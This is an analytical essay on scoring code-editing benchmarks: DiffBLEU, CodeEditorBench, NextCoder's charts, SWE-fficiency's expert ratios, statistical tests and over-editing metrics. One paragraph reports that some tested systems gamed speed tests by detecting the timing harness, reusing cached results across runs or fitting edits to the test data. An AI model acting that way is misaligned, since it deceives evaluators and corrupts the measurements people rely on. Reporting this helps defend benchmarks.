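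This makes an average hard to interpret. A model that scores 64% on the maintainability tasks may have fixed 64% of them exactly as the reference does, or all of them in ways that are 64% similar to the reference. Running tests on these files would distinguish the deletion from the loop, but the score for these two groups includes no tests.

### What a correlation across models shows

Singhal and colleagues defend DiffBLEU as a lightweight substitute for running code or static analysis because it correlates closely with both. For 27 models, they compared each model's average DiffBLEU with its average on a stricter measure. On HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 small Python functions with planted bugs, the correlation with test results was 0.978. The correlation with CodeQL's static analysis was 0.908 for maintainability and 0.719 for security, averaged over the four prompts. They suggest that the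 security correlation is lower because a vulnerability often has several good fixes.

These figures show that models whose edits resemble the references more also tend to pass more checks. They are much weaker evidence that DiffBLEU can show whether a particular edit is right. Suppose that, for every model, correct edits average a DiffBLEU of 0.5 and wrong edits 0.4, with a wide spread around both. A model that solves a share p of the tasks then averages 0.4 + 0.1p. Across models, DiffBLEU and the pass rate would correlate almost perfectly, even though the score would hardly help anyone tell a correct edit from a wrong one.

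The 27 models ranged from billion-parameter models to GPT-4, with pass rates on HumanEvalFix from 8% to 90%. Almost any measure of coding skill would rank such a mixed group in roughly the same order. The correlation would be more informative among models of similar strength, where a benchmark's ranking matters most.

Suppose a model writes the reference solution for `read_tables` but with `return` in place of `continue`. The function stops at the first empty file and silently drops the files after it. CodeQL gives no warning about `next`. Because 22 of the 23 tokens match, DiffBLEU is 0.95, compared with 0.30 for the correct loop.

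Older metrics showed a similar pattern. *CodeBLEU* (2020) reports that, across systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.92 to 0.97 on three tasks. But Chen and colleagues found that BLEU was unreliable for individual answers.

Another problem is that the correlations come from HumanEvalFix, which has tests and so doesn't need DiffBLEU. DiffBLEU is the only score for the 98 Android tasks, with no independent verdict to compare it against. The bugs in HumanEvalFix are also small and planted, and usually have one obvious repair, whereas a programmer can reduce an app's memory use in many ways.

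A model's edit may also resemble a published change because the model has memorised it. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, detects memorised patches with its own metric called DiffBLEU, which adds comparisons of code structure and data flow. NoFunEval's Android references are public changes too, so a model that reproduces one from memory gets the highest score. Singhal and colleagues accept that models may have seen some of the code but think it unlikely that they saw it paired with the benchmark's prompts.

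### A polishing rule that unchanged code can pass

CodeEditorBench also scores efficiency in its polishing tasks. Guo and colleagues count a polish as correct if the code passes all the tests and its average running time or average memory use is no higher than the original's. Unchanged code therefore meets this definition.

The scoring rule is stricter and requires the model's code to use less time or less memory than the original. In theory this rules out copies, but the same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice, and the harness averages 20 runs of the original and two of the model's code. If a copy's time and memory each came out lower half the time, independently of each other, three copies in four would pass. The real share could be smaller, because Guo and colleagues also list the original's average time and memory as limits for the run, which might stop some copies.

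Guo and colleagues note that many answers repeated the original code unchanged. Across all 19 models, 37% of the answers to polishing tasks passed the tests, and 19% also counted as more efficient.

The models' ranking uses a different figure, OptScore. With T and M for the original's time and memory, and T′ and M′ for those of the model's code,

OptScore = max(½ × [(T − T′)/T + (M − M′)/M], 0)

Answers that fail get a score of 0. A program that runs 20% faster but needs 30% more memory passes the rule above but also gets an OptScore of 0. Because negative results become 0 too, random variation can raise the score of an unchanged copy but not lower it. The effect is probably small, since GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged only 0.09%, but the differences between models are also small. The best average was 6.02%. GPT-4 came first in debugging and requirement switching but 11th of 19 in polishing, with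 1.12%.

The rule would work if an answer had to beat the original by more than the usual difference between two runs of the same code, because few copies of the original would then pass.

### Why two papers plotted only part of the benchmark

*NoFunEval* and *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the NextCoder paper, both open with a chart comparing models. Both charts include NoFunEval results only for tasks with binary oracles. The stated reason is consistency with the other benchmarks in the charts, which report pass rates.

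Neither caption identifies those tasks. Latency and resource-use tasks have only a DiffBLEU score, and runtime tasks have a speedup measurement. That leaves the tasks with a CodeQL verdict, 145 on maintainability and 41 on security, or 186 of the 397. The charts therefore omit 53% of the benchmark, including every task about speed or memory.

There is a good reason not to average all five groups. A speedup starts at 1 and has no upper limit, a similarity runs from 0 to 100, and a pass rate is a share of tasks. The full results in Aggarwal and colleagues' paper show what can go wrong:

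| Group | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 45.6 | 42.1 |
| Resource use | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| Runtime (speedup) | 3.389 | 3.006 |
| Maintainability | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| Security | 55.1 | 58.6 |
| Plain average | 40.2 | 40.9 |
| Average with speedup in percent | 107.3 | 100.4 |

Qwen has the higher average if the speedup is written as 3.389, and GPT-4o does if the same speedup is written as 338.9%, so the average is useless for ranking the two models.

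Restricting the comparison to binary oracles avoids that problem, because a pass rate has the same meaning on every benchmark. But the restriction also determines which model leads, since GPT-4o is ahead in the three groups that the charts omit and Qwen is ahead in the two that remain. The remaining verdicts also have the weakness seen in `read_tables`. If the charts show CodeQL's verdict without DiffBLEU, a deleted line counts as a success.

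### What the full table shows about NextCoder

Aggarwal and colleagues trained NextCoder-7B from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on examples of code edits. Their complete results for the two models are:

| Group | Tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | NextCoder-7B | Binary verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 47 | 26.5 | 26.4 | no |
| Resource use | 51 | 24.7 | 23.2 | no |
| Runtime (speedup) | 113 | 2.190 | 2.286 | no |
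| Maintainability | 145 | 39.3 | 46.1 | yes |
| Security | 41 | 58.7 | 65.3 | yes |

The two groups that the chart keeps improved by almost seven points each. Runtime rose by about 4%, and latency and resource use didn't improve. A reader who saw only the chart would reasonably expect the model to have improved at efficiency edits too. The training data included edits for latency and resource use, so the lack of any gain there is informative. Aggarwal and colleagues print the whole table and mention both exceptions in the text, but the chart gives a better impression than the table.

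The pattern doesn't hold for DeepSeekCoder-6.7B. After the same training, its latency rose from 20.5 to 24.8 and its resource use from 21.0 to 22.0, while its speedup fell from 2.275 to 2.150. For this model, the omitted groups contain both a gain and a loss that the chart can't show.

I would not read much into the smallest changes. 

NextCoder's loss on resource use is smaller than one task's full score, and its gain on security is smaller than the full score of three tasks. A lower DiffBLEU may also mean only that the edits look less like those of the app programmers. So the results don't show that NextCoder became worse at saving memory. They show no improvement either, though DiffBLEU might have missed one.

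Comparing the two papers' tables directly is also risky because Singhal and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 answers per task, while Aggarwal and colleagues used the single answer that the model rated most likely. Llama-3-70B's best speedup is 2.335 in the older paper and 2.816 in the newer one.

### Separate columns

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use real projects for performance edits, and they handle the problem of units in different ways. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) has 102 tasks built from expert optimisations in three Python data libraries. It reports how many edits pass the tests, how many measurably change performance, and how large those changes are, with separate columns for runtime and memory.

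They also deal with noise more carefully than CodeEditorBench does. The harness repeats each measurement until the average is stable, in several fresh copies of the software environment, and ignores any difference less than twice the size of the noise. These are their runtime results for models that could explore the project and run commands:

| | Pass the tests | Measurable change in runtime | Average speedup where measurable |
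|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 14.7% | 25.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% | 1.29 |
| Expert edits | – | 93.1% | 15.48 |

Most of the models' edits were correct but made no detectable difference, and a pass rate based on tests alone would count them as successes. The average speedup alone would put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of the experts, but its average covers 15 tasks and theirs covers 95, and Sarıkayak and colleagues attribute the model's figure to individual cases. In another of their setups, the same model's average 3,556-fold reduction in memory use over time came from a single task. Stronger models have come out since, but the reasons for reading the columns together still apply.

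Separate columns don't produce an overall ranking, though. For CodeEditorBench, Guo and colleagues rank the models within each kind of task and average the ranks, so that results in different units can be combined. But a lead of a hundredth of a point then counts as much as a lead of ten points, and adding a new model can change the others' average ranks.

### A threshold set by an expert

Setting a threshold turns a speedup into a pass-or-fail result. In *GSO* (2025), a benchmark of software optimisation, a human programmer's change sets the target speed for each task. Sarıkayak and colleagues describe the metric as the share of tasks on which at least one of a model's K attempts matches or beats the expert's runtime. With K = 1, this is a pass rate that can be compared with others.

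A pass-or-fail threshold ignores how far a result falls above or below it. If the expert made a program ten times faster and the model made it nine times faster, the model fails, just as it would if it had done nothing. In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) object to this type of score because it stays near 0% for weak models and near 100% for strong ones, which leaves little room to compare them.

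### Dividing by the expert's speedup

The SWE-fficiency benchmark scores a model's edit by dividing its speedup by that of an expert's edit. It has 498 tasks from nine Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas. If the expert made a program five times faster and the model made it 1.2 times faster, the score is 1.2 / 5, or 0.24. An edit that breaks a test counts as no speedup, so on the same task it gets 1 / 5, or 0.2. *SWE-Perf* (2025) also uses an expert's change as its reference, but measures the gains on each project's own tests. Sarıkayak and colleagues object that those tests were not designed to reveal differences in speed.

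Ratios are easier to combine across tasks because they have no unit and 1 always means parity with the expert, but there are still several ways to combine them. Ma and colleagues use the harmonic mean, the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio over the tasks. It gives the lowest ratios the most weight, so they never let a ratio fall below 0.001. Even with this floor, a model that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored 0.001 on one other would have an overall score of 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

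That explains an odd feature of their results, some of which are below.

| Model | Speedup ratio | Faster than the expert | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 43% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 46% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 52% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 47% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half of the tasks but still has a ratio of 0.148, because it fell far short on tasks where the expert found an enormous speedup. GPT-5.2 would rank first of these five by the threshold rule and Claude Opus 4.5 fourth, but Claude Opus 4.5 leads clearly by the harmonic mean. The threshold rule measures how often a model matches an expert, while the harmonic mean reflects how badly it does when it doesn't. Publishing both columns, as Ma and colleagues do, is better than choosing one.

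Normalising to an expert is now common in this field. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system that optimises code using a profiler (a tool that shows where a program spends its time), reports the same ratio on GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks. The ratio can also partly fix NoFunEval's problem. NoFunEval's runtime references average a speedup of 3.7, so GPT-4o's 3.389 becomes 92% of the reference and Qwen's 3.006 becomes 81%. But averaging those percentages with DiffBLEU would still mix speed with resemblance.

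Models can also exploit speed tests. Some of the systems that Ma and colleagues tested tried to detect when the harness was running their code, or stored results during one timing run to reuse in the next. The researchers added checks to reject both tricks. Other systems fitted their edits to the particular data in the speed test. Testing speed on inputs that the model hasn't seen, as in SWE-Opt, would help against this.

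All three approaches need a measurement. SWE-Opt shows that memory use in Python libraries can be measured, provided that someone keeps the software environment fixed and controls the noise. NoFunEval's 98 Android tasks have no such setup, so for them DiffBLEU can only measure how closely an edit resembles the one a programmer made.

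## Comparing models by their scores

On Aider's Polyglot leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort each solved 136 of the 225 exercises, a score of 60.4%. Claude solved 55 on the first attempt and averaged 28 seconds per exercise, while o3-mini solved 47 on the first attempt and averaged 125 seconds. Each run cost about $18. The pass rate doesn't reflect the difference in speed, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether the two models solved the same 136 exercises. *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026), by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, opens with a similar tie, in which two models in the same coding agent solve exactly the same number of tasks.

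### Other ways to rank models

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes, rewards a model for solving a task occasionally. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard for AI agents that fix problems in software projects, runs each model five times per task. Its results for three models show how much pass@5 can hide:

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all five times | Solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
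| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 leads on pass@5, but Claude Opus 4.6 had ten more tasks that it solved on every attempt. Claude is the better choice for a programmer who wants one edit and has no tests to check it with.

CodeEditorBench's average of ranks takes the form of a win rate, which is 1 for a model that comes first on all four kinds of task. For each kind, Guo and colleagues compute

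win rate = 1 − (rank − 1) / number of models

and then average the four results. They tested 19 models twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with three. The table gives scores and ranks for two of the models on the newer set of tasks.

| Model and prompt | Debugging | Translating | Switching | Polishing | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.6% (1st) | 46.5% (2nd) | 26.4% (1st) | 1.12% (11th) | 0.855 |
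| GPT-4, three examples | 34.5% (1st) | 51.7% (1st) | 30.3% (1st) | 1.13% (15th) | 0.816 |
| Gemini Ultra, no examples | 30.4% (2nd) | 37.8% (5th) | 4.1% (13th) | 5.31% (3rd) | 0.750 |
| Gemini Ultra, three examples | 28.6% (2nd) | 44.3% (2nd) | 15.2% (8th) | 5.62% (3rd) | 0.855 |

When given examples, GPT-4 improved on all four kinds of task and came first in three of them. Its win rate still fell, because other models improved more on the fourth, polishing, where it dropped from 11th to 15th. Two of the models above it in polishing led it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Gemini Ultra ranked first overall, although it did not come first in any of the four kinds of task.

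Aider also publishes what each run cost. Dividing that by the number of exercises solved gives a price per solution:

| Model | Score | Cost of the run | Cost per solved exercise | Seconds per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 61.7% | $186.50 | $1.34 | 133 |
| o3 | 79.6% | $111.03 | $0.62 | 114 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 64.9% | $36.83 | $0.25 | 105 |
| DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | $13.29 | $0.09 | 252 |
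| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 55.1% | $1.12 | $0.01 | 290 |

The programmer Willison, in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, pointed out that the model was much cheaper than o1, which scored lower. But the price of a run doesn't include the programmer's time. DeepSeek V3 failed 15 more exercises than o1, and repairing one bad edit by hand can easily cost more than the whole DeepSeek run.

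Recorded costs can also be wrong. Willison (2025) describes a mistake in Aider's $6.32 figure for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison's own software had a similar bug, which left out the model's reasoning tokens, although Google bills them as output. By the time Aider's Paul Gauthier found the error, Google had withdrawn that version, so nobody could measure the true cost.

### How far chance can move a score

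A benchmark's tasks are a small selection from all the tasks its builders might have used, and a different selection would give a different score. If a model would solve a share p of all such tasks, its pass rate on N of them has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score covers the true share about 95% of the time. With 225 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.3 points and the interval is plus or minus 6.5 points. Chance therefore matters much more on some benchmarks than on others:

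| Benchmark | Separate tasks | 95% interval at a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| CanItEdit | 105 | ±9.6 points |
| EDIT-Bench | 108 | ±9.4 points |
| Aider's first benchmark | 133 | ±8.5 points |
| Aider Polyglot | 225 | ±6.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| CodeEditorBench | 7,961 | ±1.1 points |

The table counts each piece of code in CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench once, leaving out reworded or translated versions of the same problem. Counting every version would make the intervals too narrow (±6.8 and ±4.2 points), because versions of the same problem are not independent.

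The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample, but none of the benchmarks in the table is a random sample. Polyglot's interval, for example, shows only how much a score might change with a different set of equally hard exercises.

### Did training improve NextCoder?

The NextCoder models are a good test of these ideas. Aggarwal and colleagues made the largest, NextCoder-32B, from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On Polyglot the score rose from 16.4% to 21.9%, or from 37 exercises to about 49. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

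√(0.219 × 0.781 / 225 + 0.164 × 0.836 / 225) = 0.037

The gain of 5.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 12.8. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven. On CanItEdit, NextCoder-32B passed 62.4% of the problems and its base model 61.0%, a difference of three problems out of 210, or 0.3 standard errors. NextCoder-32B also solved about two fewer of the 164 problems in HumanEvalFix than its base model, a difference that is just as likely to be chance.

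Part of NextCoder's gain on Polyglot could also come from a change in the harness or hosting. The base model's 16.4% matches Aider's own leaderboard run from December 2024, and Aggarwal and colleagues ran NextCoder later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 14 exercises between Aider's December and January runs, two more than NextCoder gained over its base model.

The NextCoder paper reports two scores for the base model on Aider's first benchmark, 75.2% in one table and 72.9% in another. NextCoder-32B, which was trained from that model, scored 74.7%. Training therefore either lowered the score by 0.5 points or raised it by 1.8, depending on which base score is used.

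The best evidence for the training method is that all five models Aggarwal and colleagues applied it to improved on CanItEdit, by 1.4, 2.1, 2.4, 5.3 and 11.5 points. If the training had no effect, all five would improve about once in 32 times. But the result depends on what share of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the method is set to change. The 7-billion-weight model scored 48.1% on CanItEdit before training. Changing 5% of its weights raised the score to 50.5%, while changing 20% lowered it to 45.7% and changing 50% lowered it to 43.3%. When a developer tries several settings and publishes the one that does best on a benchmark, part of that setting's lead on the benchmark is luck.

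### Comparing the same tasks

Treating the two Polyglot runs as independent wastes information, because both models attempted the same 225 exercises. They tend to both fail the hard exercises and both solve the easy ones, so only the exercises that one model solved and the other failed help to decide which model is better.

Let b be the number of tasks that only the first model solved, and c the number that only the second solved. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c tasks is like a coin toss. The gap in standard errors is then about

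(b − c) / √(b + c)

Statisticians call this McNemar's test. For NextCoder-32B and its base model, b − c is about 12, but b and c themselves depend on how many exercises both models solved. Here are four possibilities:

| Solved by both | Only NextCoder | Only the base model | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 12 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 27 | 22 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 17 | 32 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 41 | 29 | 1.4 |

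People usually take a difference seriously once it reaches about two standard errors. The last row shows roughly what would happen if the models' successes were unrelated, which is unlikely for a model and its fine-tuned copy. If the copy still solves almost everything the original solved, the gain is convincing. The published totals fit all four rows, so running the test requires the pass-or-fail result for each exercise from both runs. Aider's leaderboard also gives totals.

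On CanItEdit, the pass-or-fail results for each problem would not be strong evidence that NextCoder-32B is better than its base model. In the most favourable case, NextCoder-32B solved three problems that its base model failed, and failed none that the base model solved. If the two models were equally good, all three differences would favour the same model one time in four by chance.

Some benchmarks publish the per-task results that a paired test needs. Ruby on Rails (2026) tests AI agents on work with its web framework, and its leaderboard includes a grid of results for each task. Those results matter for its own ranking because the totals are so close. Claude Opus 5 passed 58 of 63 runs, and Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 each passed 57, a difference too small to be a reason to prefer any of the three.

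### Running the same model again

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same tasks can give a different score. SWE-rebench ran each model five times, so the size of this variation can be estimated. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 18 tasks in some runs but not others. Even if it had a 50% chance at each of them, the least predictable case, its total would typically vary by about two tasks from run to run (√(18 × 0.25) ≈ 2.1). Claude Opus 4.6 had six such tasks, so its total would vary by about one.

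Averaging several runs reduces the effect of run-to-run variation but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few tasks. A hundred runs on 105 problems would measure precisely how well a model does on those problems, but how well it does on others would remain uncertain.

Some researchers avoid the randomness instead. Guo and colleagues had each model always pick its most likely next token, and Chi and colleagues turned randomness off for models with that option. This makes a score easier to reproduce, but it can't show how reliable the model is at its normal settings.

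Scores on Polyglot have changed by more than we would expect from such randomness. When Aider launched the benchmark, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 15.1%. A run nine days later scored 18.2%, or seven more exercises. The second run's label contains "ex-as-sys", which suggests that Aider had moved the examples in its prompt. OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest" went from 27.1% in February 2025 to 45.3% in March, but that name always points to the newest version, so the two scores belong to different models.

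### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so many of its tasks that too few remain to separate them. Aider retired its first benchmark at that point, when the leading model solved 112 of 133 exercises and each new record added one or two. Suppose a new model solved the same 112 exercises and two more. By the coin-toss argument, two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided half the time. A new model that still solved all 112 would need to solve six of the remaining 21 before the odds fell below one in 20.

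Polyglot replaced that benchmark in December 2024, and the best score rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Best score | Exercises left |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 61.7% | 86 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 81 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.9% | 79 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 61 |
| April 2025 | o3 with GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 39 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 84.9% | 34 |
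| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 88% | 27 |

The scores up to April 2025 come from Aider. The figure for o3-pro comes from a public tracker of benchmark scores, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports the last one. In eight months, the number of unsolved Polyglot exercises fell from 86 to 27, close to the 21 that had led Aider to retire the old benchmark. A post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 89.4%, or about three more exercises than GPT-5. That lead is much too small to show which model edits code better.

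Aider's leaderboard seems to have stopped keeping up with new models. Steel.dev, which copies its scores, still ranked GPT-5 first in June 2026, ten months after that model's release and despite the higher score reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Aider itself is still in development. What's Trending in AI recorded a change to its code on 22 May 2026. Model developers kept reporting Polyglot scores for a while after GPT-5. ByteDance reported a score of 80% for its Seed 2.0 Pro model in February 2026, according to the same public tracker.

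When a saturated benchmark isn't replaced, single mistakes determine the order at the top of its ranking. SvelteBench, which tests whether models can write code for the web framework Svelte, is an example. In December 2026, 39 models had a perfect score, including Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, ranked below all of them with 98.9%.

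### Whether benchmarks agree

Chi and colleagues report EDIT-Bench's correlations with three public leaderboards, including the weak one with Polyglot. The intervals and the last column in the table below are recalculated from the published correlations and numbers of models. The last column gives the chance of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one reported if the two rankings were unrelated.

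| Compared with | Shared models | Correlation | 95% interval | Published chance | Recalculated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot | 17 | 0.24 | −0.27 to 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Chatbot Arena (coding) | 30 | 0.11 | −0.26 to 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Two of the three published figures are inconsistent with the rest of the row, and both make the correlation look more certain than it is. With so few models, all three results are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. Even a correlation of 0.65 would leave more than half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other.

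Chi and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak agreement. Many questions in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, contain no code. EDIT-Bench and Polyglot both require a specified edit, while the other two allow freer answers. And Polyglot's exercises don't reflect the intentions of real users, as the other three do.

The correlations give little support to any of these explanations. Chatbot Arena has the lowest correlation with EDIT-Bench, as the first explanation predicts. But if the kind of answer mattered most, EDIT-Bench should correlate more strongly with Polyglot than with SWE-bench, and its correlation with Polyglot is slightly lower. If real users' intentions mattered most, EDIT-Bench should correlate more strongly with Chatbot Arena than with Polyglot, but its correlation with Chatbot Arena is lower. The intervals overlap so much that these comparisons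 can't rule out any of the explanations either.

Differences in how the benchmarks run the models are at least as plausible a cause. Polyglot's main score includes a second attempt and EDIT-Bench's doesn't. A second attempt can change how models rank, as it did with o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning effort may matter too. GPT-5 led Polyglot at its high setting, but on EDIT-Bench, at its default medium setting, it ranked below the smaller GPT-5 mini. Comparing EDIT-Bench scores with Polyglot's first-attempt scores at the same reasoning effort would show how much of the disagreement comes from the set-up and how much from the tasks.

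### Before believing that one model edits better

In September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about a week. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, noted that the published scores alone would put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie objected that developers often publish such numbers with very little about the harness, the prompts or the way they sampled the answers. A reader who wants to know whether a lead is real should check the following:

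- **The exact models.** A name such as "chatgpt-4o-latest" can refer to different models a month apart, and reasoning effort can matter as much as the model. On Polyglot, xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored 34.7% at low effort and 49.3% at high.
- **The set-up.** Both models need the same tasks, harness and number of attempts, and an edit format that doesn't handicap one of them. A baseline copied from an old leaderboard may fail this check.
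- **The gap in tasks.** Converting percentages into numbers of tasks quickly exposes leads of two or three. On a benchmark of about 200 tasks, a gap of less than ten points needs results for each task to support it.
- **Results for each task.** These show how many tasks each model solved that the other failed, and allow a paired test.
- **Repeated runs.** If one model's score varies by three tasks between runs, a lead of three tasks over another model means little.
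- **The room left at the top.** When both models solve nearly everything, a tie may only mean that the tasks are too easy.
- **Who chose the settings.** A developer who tuned a model or prompt on the benchmark will get a better score there than on new tasks.
- **What passing means.** The tests may accept wrong edits from one model more often than from the other, so a stronger suite can reverse a small lead.
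- **A second benchmark with different tasks.** A model that leads on exercises may not lead on real users' requests, so the benchmark closest to the intended work should count most.

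## Measuring changes nobody asked for

A pass rate doesn't reveal over-editing, since the one-line fix to `moving_average` and the ten-line rewrite both pass. Measuring over-editing requires examining the change itself and working out which parts were needed to fulfill the request.

### Changed lines that no test runs

Cassano and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such changes in CanItEdit with ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that the tests never run. CanItEdit's tests run every line of the reference solution, so a changed line that no test runs is probably one that the request didn't call for. They compute ExcessCode only for answers that pass, averaging it over each problem's passing answers and then over the problems that the model solved at least once.

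The rewrite of `moving_average` removes four lines and adds ten. Its three tests, on `[2, 4, 6]`, `[1, 1, 1, 5]` and `[]`, run all the new lines except the one that raises an error when the window is below 1, so ExcessCode is 1/14 of the changed lines, or 7%. The running total was just as unnecessary, but it doesn't count because the tests run it. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) object to coverage metrics because tests may run lines the task doesn't require. ExcessCode can catch an extra function that nothing calls, or error handling for a case the tests leave out, but not much else.

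The published scores are hard to use. GPT-4 scored 0.15 with detailed instructions, and one small DeepSeek model scored 2.79 with short ones. A share can't exceed 1, so these are probably percentages, which would mean that the tests ran nearly everything GPT-4 changed. The standard errors are often more than half the size of the scores, which is too large to rank most of the models.

Cassano and colleagues' printed code for the metric also differs from their definition. It counts all the lines in the output of Python's `Differ` tool, including unchanged ones, so a small change in a long file would get too low a score. The printed code would also crash, because it tries to take the length of an object that has none. The published scores presumably come from another version.

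### Bugs whose smallest repair is known

Zhu and colleagues created the bugs themselves, so they didn't have to guess which changes were necessary. They took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests, and had a program insert one or two small faults into each correct solution. The program might turn `<` into `<=`, shift a list index by one or reverse a sort order. They kept a task only if the faulty function failed its tests.

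The intended repair just undoes the faults. In half of the tasks it changes a single token, and it never touches more than two lines. The researchers used a program rather than a language model to write the bugs because it gave them tighter control over how small and local each fault was.

To measure the size of an edit, they remove comments and formatting, split the code into tokens (here names, operators, punctuation and so on) and count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the other. They then divide by the length of the longer version. If d is that distance, C the faulty function, G the reference repair and M the model's repair,

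excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the reference repair replaces one of them. The reference distance is 1/100. A model makes the same repair but also inserts 60 tokens of input checks, so its version has 160 tokens and differs from the faulty function by 61 token changes. Its excess is 61/160 − 1/100, or about 0.37. An excess of 0 means the model changed as large a share of the function as the reference did.

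The score depends on the length of the function. The same 60 extra tokens in a 1,000-token function would give a score of 61/1,060 − 1/1,000, or about 0.06, although a reviewer would have just as much new code to read.

The metric also measures only the size of an edit. The wrong fix to `moving_average` replaces one token, `window`, with `1`, while the reference inserts two, `+ 1`. The function's body has 37 tokens, so the wrong fix has an excess of 1/37 − 2/39, or about −0.02, which is better than the reference. Zhu and colleagues compute the metric only for repairs that pass the tests. This stops a model from earning a good score by changing nothing, but a wrong fix that passes the tests can still score well.

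A short edit can still make code harder to follow, so they also report added cognitive complexity:

added cognitive complexity = K(M) − K(G)

K is a score for how hard code is to read. Roughly, it adds a point for every branch or loop and another for each level of nesting. The reference version of `moving_average` has one loop and scores 1. The rewrite has one loop and two `if` statements, with no nesting, and scores 3, so its added complexity is 2.

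### Checking the metric against people

Zhu and colleagues asked three programmers with five to ten years' experience to compare 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same function and passed its tests, and the programmers saw neither the models' names nor the scores. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which stayed more faithful to the original.

| Judgement | Excess edit distance agrees | Added complexity agrees |
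|---|---|---|
| Easier to review | 94.8% | 72.7% |
| More faithful | 96.9% | 69.2% |

The percentages cover only pairs in which a majority of the programmers preferred one repair. Random guessing would match the majority about half the time, so added complexity is a fairly weak guide to what reviewers prefer. Excess edit distance is a very good guide, though the study was small and the programmers knew the researchers.

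People can prefer the smaller of two repairs even when the larger one contains nothing unnecessary, so one person audited 100 passing repairs with a high excess, again without knowing which model wrote them. The audit found unnecessary changes in 79 repairs and valid alternative fixes in 17, while four were unclear. A high excess is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a particular repair. The average over hundreds of tasks is more reliable, because a few valid alternatives can't account for a large gap between two models.

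### How much models over-edit

Models vary widely in how much code they insert to fix the same bug. GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines to repair an off-by-one error. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

They then ran the 400 tasks on 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Each combination attempted the tasks once with an ordinary request to fix the function and once with an added instruction to keep the original code. The table shows five models with reasoning turned on.

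| Model | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added complexity | Pass rate when asked to keep the code | Excess when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% | 0.232 | 0.67 | 78.2% | 0.171 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

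With the ordinary request, GPT-5.5 had a respectable pass rate but about four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7. Its excess was 0.299 with reasoning on or off.

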